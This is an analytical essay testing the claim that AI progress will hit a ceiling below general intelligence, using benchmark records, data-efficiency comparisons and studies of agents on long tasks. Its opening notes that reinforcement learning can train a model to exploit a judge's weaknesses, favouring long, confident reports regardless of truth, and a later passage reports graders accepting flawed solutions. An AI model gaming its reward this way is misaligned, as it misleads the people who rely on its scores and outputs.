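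Most of these tests also have answers that a program can mark. To score a legal opinion or a plan for a new school, developers have to use people's ratings or another model's judgement instead. The survey warns that as the reward becomes less independent of the model being trained, the gains depend more on the starting model, the choice of tasks and weaknesses in the judge that the model can exploit. If a judge prefers long, confident reports, RL will train the model to write them, and a rising score won't show whether their claims are true.

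## The record of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, operate at the scale the glass ceiling hypothesis is about, while most experiments use small models. Since 2022, well-informed people have claimed several times that progress had stalled or soon would. Most of those claims have a date, so readers can check what happened next.

### A measure that spans several years

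A single test stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps make it possible to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

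score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2, a model at 130 on the index would score 12 per cent, a model at 140 would score 50, one at 150 would score 88 and one at 160 would score 98. The rise from 150 to 160 adds only 10 percentage points to the score, compared with 38 for the rise from 140 to 150. A curve that flattens near the top of one benchmark is therefore not evidence of a ceiling on ability.

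Epoch AI's index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on data from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166. Other editions of the index give the two models 125.8 and 167, but these differences don't matter, because the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

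An index point has meaning only in relation to the tests in the index, so a steady rise of 14 points a year does not show that intelligence in general grows by equal steps. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November 2026, so later scores may not be comparable with the ones given here.

### Claims of a stall, and what followed

Marcus gave the "wall" its name in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. He suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." He also cited a contest in the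 dungeon game NetHack, in which a program that manipulated symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

Marcus was wrong about the timing on reasoning and common sense, because models improved a great deal over the next few years. His case against scale alone was stronger on truthfulness and toxicity, since developers relied heavily on further training with human ratings to reduce false and toxic output. His claim of "diminishing returns" is harder to judge. If it means that each improvement requires more resources than the last, the scaling laws of 2020 already implied it. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He gave no date for that claim, so it can't be tested against the record so far.

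At the end of 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the argument over scaling as a debate between two invented characters in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023). His Skeptic made several claims specific enough to check, including "We're about to run out of high quality language data next year." The growth in training text from Llama 3 to Llama 4 Scout shows that this claim was wrong.

The Skeptic also said of benchmarks that "performance seems to be plateauing", because Google's Gemini Ultra had used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly beating it. This was true of 2023. On Epoch AI's index, no model surpassed GPT-4 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus did so by only 0.3 points. But the plateau was temporary. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7, more than 16 points above GPT-4.

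Programming was another of the Skeptic's examples. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, GPT-4 solved 1.7 per cent and Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the same kind of task, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, but these caveats don't come close to explaining the whole difference.

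According to the Skeptic, training an AI that could reliably write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP, 200 million times the training compute of Grok 4, and 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial research contribution. Contributing to a paper is easier than writing one unaided. Still, the Skeptic treated the compute estimate as a requirement, although the direct approach gives only an upper bound.

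The claim that nobody had shown how to "actually increase the model's underlying abilities with RL" was reasonable in 2023. RL has since produced the practical gains that the Skeptic doubted, though researchers still disagree about whether they reflect better "underlying" abilities. Patel agreed that language models would fail to reach AGI if neither self-play nor synthetic data worked. He gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together lead to AGI by 2040, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

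### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the end of pretraining

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was better than its predecessors, but that the gain was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion might not be better at programming at all. According to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*, OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good data, and said that training on machine-written text made the new model too similar to the old ones.

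Reuters reported in the same week that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading believer in scale, thought results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued", which was Reuters' paraphrase. Sutskever himself called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* notes that he had a commercial interest in this view, because his new company had much less money than its rivals.

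OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the index, about 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o. It was also about 2 points above the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to models that do not reason at length before answering, although that line includes GPT-4.5. Pretraining was therefore still producing gains. But o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 5 points higher. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which cost customers far less and scored 137.5, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API that summer.

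The reports of November 2024 were therefore right about one method, pretraining. Larger runs had become a slow and expensive way to improve a model, though "plateau" overstated the slowdown. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* drew roughly this conclusion at the time. It added that o1 might offer another way forward and that its author would not bet against further progress.

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever went further and said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet. He gave no date, and estimates of the stock of text put the data wall no earlier than about 2026, so the prediction couldn't be tested at the time. Pretraining had not ended by September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited the new model partly to a major investment in pretraining. A year after his talk, Sutskever told Patel's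 podcast that scaling had dominated from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In the Reuters interview, he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. One can't refute a claim about eras when their dates change like this. His prediction that new methods will matter more than larger versions of old ones is as consistent with the fourth claim being false as it is with a ceiling.

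### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" On the index, GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above OpenAI's o3, released that April. OpenAI had released its improvements in small steps, so each one looked modest to people who had used the one before. GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models.

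It was fair to call GPT-5 "underwhelming" given its advance publicity, but large gains about four months later undercut the idea that progress had stalled. The Decoder reports that on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks in 44 fields, the score rose from 38.8 per cent with GPT-5 to 70.9 per cent with GPT-5.2 in December. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 17.6 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 52.9 per cent with GPT-5.2, released four weeks later.

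The table gives the highest score on Epoch AI's index at the time of each episode and a year later. This edition of the index starts after Marcus's 2022 essay.

| Episode | Best score then | Best score a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's Skeptic, December 2023 | 126.2 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| Reports on Orion and pretraining, November 2024 | 136.6 | 150.3 | 13.7 |
| Release of GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 142.7 | 156.2 | 13.5 |
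| Release of GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

The gains shrink slightly down the table, but the years overlap and most scores are uncertain by two or three points. The last row also ends just before GPT-6 Astra. From early June until the end of August 2026, no new model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. The trend line, fitted to models up to June, implied about 165.3 for early September, and Astra then scored 166. The three flat months did not indicate a ceiling, and neither did the flat year after GPT-4.

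Optimists have also mistimed their predictions. Marcus's 2022 essay opens with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in May 2024 that Orion would probably be significantly better than its predecessor. People who predicted continued progress have had a better record than people who announced its end, but the progress has often come by a different route than they expected.

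### The hardest tests

Researchers created some benchmarks because models had mastered earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent.

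GPT-6 Astra has two scores because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model what is on the screen and controls how much of the earlier game remains available to it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing long records, the score was 99.9 per cent. OpenAI quotes the higher score, but the lower one should be compared with 0.50, and it is still a very large gain for six months.

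This result is some evidence against the glass ceiling hypothesis, because the games test whether a system can learn something that its training text does not contain. But the games are short, their rules are exact, and a program can score them. Learning an unfamiliar job over several months has none of those features. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, a figure also reported by Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the set in June 2026 with a corrected one, which has 43 problems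 in Tier 4.

The correction explains little of the rise. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and no model could have got credit for them, the launch score of 5 per cent would have been about 9 per cent of the sound problems. Scores also rose quickly from one model to the next. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was below 10 per cent in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75 and Claude Fable 5 88 on the corrected set.

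The non-profit METR tests models on tasks closer to real work. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

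A time horizon is hard to measure when a model succeeds at nearly everything. If the longest tasks take people about two days and the model still completes most of them, its success rate never falls to 50 per cent within the measured range. The estimated horizon then depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the success curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) therefore gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that values above that are unreliable with its current tasks. A flat line at 16 hours would reflect the limits of those tasks. For the same reason, METR's data can't show whether the doubling continued through 2026.

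Companies' own figures, which go up to November 2026, show no sign of a stall, though they are weaker evidence than independent tests because developers choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work done by typing commands to a computer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, while the other models in the comparison scored between 18 and 21.

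### Dividing the credit

Frontier models' improvement could come from more compute, more text or better methods, and the strength of the glass ceiling hypothesis depends on which contributed most. Running out of new text would end the gains if most of them came from text, but would matter much less if most came from methods.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scale and better algorithms, using more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for a little more every year as methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger training runs, which include more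 text, and the rest to better algorithms.

Shares like these seem to show what would happen if one source of progress faltered. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, for a combined factor of 15. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the combined factor would be 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be about a quarter slower, which is still far from a halt.

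This calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every size, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By testing the main innovations in small models and adding estimates for others from the literature, they could account for a factor of less than 100. They attribute most of the remaining gain to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. If that is right, some of the progress credited to algorithms also depended on more compute, and algorithmic gains would slow if compute stopped growing.

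Both studies end before reasoning models appeared and concern how efficiently a model learns to predict text. For later years, comparing pairs of closely related models is more informative. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's index.

| Pair of models | Main difference | Index scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | Model size, with about the same amount of text | 115.4 → 125.5 |
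| Llama 3.1, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters | Model size, with about the same amount of text | 125.5 → 129.0 |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3, 70 billion parameters each | 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and newer methods | 113.6 → 122.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | RL and long reasoning | 133.1 → 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary and "thinking" versions of July 2025 | Training for long reasoning | 139.0 → 144.8 |
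| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | RL and long reasoning, among other changes | 137.6 → 150.0 |

The Llama 3.1 models come close to the situation the hypothesis describes, in which models grow but the supply of text stays fixed. Making the model nearly nine times larger raised its score by 10 points, and making it almost six times larger again added only 3.5. The gain per doubling of size fell by more than half, which would have been a severe slowdown for a developer who could only increase model size. The scores are uncertain, especially for the smallest model, but the pattern matches what the scaling laws predict.

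In the next rows, DeepSeek gained 6.6 points in under a month with RL that took a few per cent of the pretraining compute. The frontier among models that do not reason at length took about a year to gain as much. Some of the improvement did not depend on long answers. In March 2025, DeepSeek released an update of V3, built on the same base model, that still answered without long reasoning and scored 137.1, four points more than the original.

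In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training instead of a larger pretraining run. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier progress comes only from adding data and compute to the same training method. A supporter of the hypothesis can fairly reply that this result isn't evidence against a ceiling on that method, since OpenAI had switched to another.

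Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was large enough to see in the overall trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, each time using only the earlier data and checking the predictions against later results. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the September 2026 data, the capabilities index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

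The fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at this kind of work, although there were also too few early results to detect a change reliably. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be much weaker in other fields.

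The speed-up also does not line up neatly with the release of the first reasoning models. When Epoch AI estimated its date from the data, it found that progress on the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, five months before those models came out, while progress on METR's measure sped up by 40 per cent in October. Developers used more RL, let models write long chains of reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer, all at the same time. The overall trend does not show how much each change contributed, and each has a different cost and a different limit.

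Part of the speed-up may be temporary because, as Ord pointed out, expanding RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small part of training. A trend measured during that period would look steadier than the RL expansion behind it.

Outsiders can't tell how much compute and design each contributed to the closed models of 2026, because there is no public estimate of the models' training compute. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to investment in pretraining, RL and alignment, without giving amounts. Latent Space describes it as OpenAI's first model from the Stargate data centres and as "lightly looped", which would mean that it runs some of its layers more than once. If both descriptions are right, compute and design changed in the same release.

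### Extending the line

Measured performance had not levelled off by late 2026, so claims that it had done so by 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 were false, except where they concerned pretraining alone. Patel's Believer, the Skeptic's opponent, cites Moore's law, the decades-long trend in chip production, when discussing what such a record means for the future, and points out that engineers kept finding a way past each predicted end. Marcus cites the same trend but points out that it arguably began to slow anyway. Past failed warnings are a reason to distrust a new one that rests on the same reasoning, but they are a poor reason to dismiss one that rests on a count of something finite.

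A performance curve is a poor guide to when an input will run out. If developers use 2.4 times as much text each year as the year before, they will have used only 17 per cent of the supply two years before it runs out and 42 per cent one year before. Performance could stay on trend throughout. That would show that the inputs had been sufficient so far, but a forecast has to depend on how much of them is left.

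The record also mostly covers tasks that someone can score. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. The measured gains still stand, but this result means that a system can move a long way up the index without an equal gain in general usefulness, which matters for the hypothesis's third claim.

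In October 2026, METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, which let it assess the inputs to AI progress directly instead of extrapolating from a trend. According to Globaia's summary of the report, METR found no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of still faster progress significant. This is better evidence against an imminent data wall than any benchmark, but it covers only one company and one year. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and said it might have missed some. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

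## What current systems still cannot learn

General intelligence includes learning things that nobody has prepared in advance, and the leading models of 2026 are still weak at this. They need far more data than people do, they stop learning when their developers release them, and they often fail at long tasks whose details nobody has written down. These weaknesses are the best evidence for the hypothesis's third claim, that AI will level off below general intelligence, but serious attempts to fix some of them have barely begun.

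### How much data people need

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many. Patel estimates that frontier models train on close to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in, but that would require about 200 trillion tokens, five times what Meta used for Llama 4 Scout.

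Most four-year-olds talk well after hearing fewer words than current language models are trained on. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, makes a deliberately high estimate of 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for four years, or about 105 million words. Its author thinks the true number is probably ten to a hundred times smaller.

Driving shows a similar gap. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow.

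The human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model, which weakens the objection that evolution did most of our training before we were born. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can store roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that has to describe the rest of the body. The smallest Llama 3.1 model needs about 12 gigabytes, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, which adds that genes can't contain a particular language because children learn whichever one they hear. Evolution may instead have given us a better way of learning. Second Thoughts guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices tested by natural selection, far more than have gone into any language model. That would explain why people learn from less data than models do, but the gap would remain.

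Children also see, touch and hear much that isn't language. Villalobos and colleagues counted video at 30 tokens per second. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 11 billion tokens through sight by age 18. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions across all the senses.

| What the person has taken in | Approximate tokens | Llama 3's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
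| Language by age four, high estimate | 140 million | 107,000 |
| Language by adulthood | 200 million | 75,000 |
| Sight by adulthood, at 30 tokens a second | 11 billion | 1,300 |
| All senses, at 100 billion tokens | 100 billion | 150 |

Patel replies that the extra data can't be what makes people intelligent, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is a good argument that no single sense is necessary, but a weaker one that people could do without all of them, because a blind child still hears, handles objects and learns what happens when they fall. So the language-only comparison probably overstates the gap, though a factor of 150 would still be large.

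Model size may explain part of why models need more text than people do. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model (Patel's guess), and larger models learn more from each token. But the Chinchilla formula limits how much text a larger model can save. When a developer divides compute well, the formula's size term and data term are nearly equal. An unlimited model has no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term almost twice as large. That takes about 8.5 times less text with the 2022 values and 7 times less with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. Kim and colleagues projected a factor of about five for unlimited ensembles on a fixed text. If these curves are anywhere near right, people learn by some method that current models lack.

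The comparison with people shows that general intelligence doesn't require trillions of tokens of text. Usable public text comes to roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, equal to half a million lifetimes of listening and reading, so a learner as efficient as a person would never come close to running out. But today's methods have not reached general intelligence with as little data as a person uses, and nothing in the experiments with fixed text suggests that they are about to.

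Data efficiency matters less for common tasks. As Patel says, a company can train a model once on every public program on GitHub and spread the cost over billions of uses, whereas nobody would train a person who had to read that much before writing a good program. He expects this to work well for routine office tasks and badly for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems.

### Rare skills, one at a time

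Models that need many examples to learn do worst on whatever seldom appears in their training data. In the skill-ranking theory of scaling, with the exponent fitted earlier, the 1,000th most common skill appears about 38 times less often than the 100th, so a model would need about 38 times as much text to get as many examples of it. The theory fits the measurements only loosely, but any long list of rare skills would pose the same difficulty.

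Developers get round this by giving models many more examples of rare cases. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, writes that to make a model sensible about a niche in finance or healthcare, a laboratory may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, remove poor material and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, it may have to build many simulated websites for practice. Ng adds that even after training on the public web, models struggle to imitate some writing styles that many editors could manage.

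Patel found the same pattern in job advertisements from data suppliers, including one for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He reckons that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, whereas an office worker can learn Word with far fewer teachers.

The position paper *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built exact systems of concepts and rules. For other fields, it proposes that researchers first build such systems, for example maps of how medical facts relate, and then use them to generate lessons for small specialist models. It is hard to tell whether mathematics is special because of its concepts, as the paper argues, or simply because its answers are easy to check.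 Either way, the paper describes a limit of one method and proposes another.

Ng expects the piecemeal approach to keep producing rapid progress. It could still leave a permanent gap, because a laboratory must know a skill exists before it can order data for it, and some skills are specific to one office or one machine.

### Learning after release

A person can learn a rare skill on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't retain what it works out for a customer unless other software stores it. As Second Thoughts puts it, "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job."

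The November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* was originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

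AlphaStar reached the top league, but its win rate then levelled off. Some leading players think this was because the league has only about 200 players in each region, so opponents met the program repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while it could not learn theirs. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is still true that a test with fixed questions doesn't measure whether a system can adapt when an opponent, a law or a customer changes.

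The essay's claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field is too strong. Some mathematicians now credit AI with substantial contributions to their papers, so a system with frozen parameters can evidently produce something new, at least where it can check its own reasoning.

A system with enough fixed skills could still match the median person on most tasks, so the argument matters mainly for stricter definitions of AGI.

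The simplest reply is that a model can learn from its context window without any change to its parameters. The context window is the text available to the model while it works, which may include instructions, earlier attempts and notes. In August 2025, Second Thoughts doubted that this was real learning. If models could pick up a new idea from a few examples, they should have been able to solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, and they couldn't. Perhaps the examples only reminded them of ideas from training.

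That evidence no longer holds, because GPT-6 Astra did well on a test from the same series, playing games whose rules it had to discover as it went. Its score also rose sharply with software that managed long records better, which suggests that part of the weakness was in keeping track of experience.

Games are short, though, and the other doubts remain. Processing a very long context takes a lot of compute. People can set a memory aside for weeks and recover it when it becomes relevant, which current models do poorly. Copying what one system has learned into a shared model could also expose private information, since an AI that has worked as an accountant will have learned its clients' secrets as well as how to do the job. Nobody has shown how to merge such an AI with one that has worked as a therapist.

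Models trained by reward also learn slowly from long projects, since a month-long project marked only pass or fail provides just one bit of feedback. People learn more from a project because they notice things throughout it. Continual learning therefore depends on data efficiency, and solving one without the other might not help much.

### Long jobs on a computer

Office work tests several of these weaknesses together. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Tasks in the original OSWorld, on which the best models score around 80 per cent, took a median of about two minutes.

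In one of the new tasks, an agent must file an expense claim. It has to read a guide, collect receipts from email and bank records, find an employee's details in an old report, and use an awkward reimbursement website. Halfway through, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another model.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. At the launch in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and earned 54.8 per cent of the available credit. It must have earned about 43 per cent on average on the tasks it did not complete, so it usually did part of the work before going wrong. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5 per cent of the credit with a sixth as much output as Claude Opus 4.8, but completed only 13 per cent of the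 tasks.

The agents forgot conditions they had been given, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They seldom failed because of clicking or programming. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that took people under 45 minutes. Neither completed any that took people more than 163 minutes, though this longest group can contain only a small part of the 108 tasks.

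Later scores are higher but not directly comparable. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7 per cent of tasks completed and 77.9 per cent partial credit. Anthropic reported these scores itself, on a later release of the benchmark and with changes to the tasks and the grading. An agent from Simular AI, a company that helped to create the benchmark, completed 28.25 per cent of tasks, according to the company. Performance has probably risen a good deal in a few months, but the size of the gain is unclear, and the benchmark is too new to show that a weakness persists.

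### Research without an answer key

Research is even harder to score, because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested it without relying on overworked conference reviewers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

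One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model's predictions to be trusted. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

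The papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. Both agents began with sensible ideas, close to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing experiments. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside a model, all of which failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

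AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. If models can recognise good research better than they can produce it, developers could use their judgements as rewards in reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or just rejects everything.

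The study covered only two papers, and the human reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor set-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study shows that agents lacked research judgement in mid-2026, but it can't show that this will continue, and newer models have come out since.

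### Could automated research solve the problem?

Many people at AI companies expect AI to remove these weaknesses by taking over AI research. Tom Davidson defends a version of that view in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI systems to match people at AI research, improve their own software faster and faster, and discover a learning method at least as data-efficient as human learning. AI systems could then use that method to learn other jobs from modest amounts of experience.

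His argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network for either game. Likewise, the transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robots, and humans can learn mathematics even though their ability to learn evolved long before mathematics existed. A learning method that AI systems develop on digital tasks should therefore work on other kinds of task too. He thinks collecting the data would not take long. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience.

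Davidson concedes that data problems would cause some delays. A shortage of data might significantly slow the first stage, in which AI learns to do AI research. After that, models would have to learn new techniques without the millions of tutorials and programs from which they learned the old ones. Data better than any human expert's would also be harder to produce than data copied from experts. He argues that these problems would slow each advance, but progress would still accelerate. If advances that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

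This assumes that the steps would have become shorter. Davidson admits that they might not, because some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. He treats this as a limit on compute, not data, and says it could very plausibly block the explosion. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past algorithmic progress depended on scale, which makes this a serious worry.

Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues the opposite in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies lack the material for that practice, he argues, and data efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice on negotiating and running companies but has hardly any complete records of people doing it. For most jobs, Reed says, training on existing text is like teaching a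 chess program from commentary without the games. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether a simulation of it rewards the right things. Even in software, he reports, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer. He therefore expects AI to learn most jobs through slow, expensive use in the real economy.

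Neither Reed nor Davidson defends a glass ceiling. Reed says superintelligence is possible through practice in the world, which is another source of learning and so contradicts the fourth claim. They disagree about how much of that practice is necessary and how soon it can start. Reed's point about missing data is weaker against an efficient learner than he suggests, since a new employee also starts with no record of the job and gains experience by doing it. His better argument is to ask how a laboratory would recognise an efficient learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Davidson's answer is to develop methods on some digital tasks, such as mathematics, and test them on very different ones, such as accounting software or government computer systems, with a few real jobs as a check.

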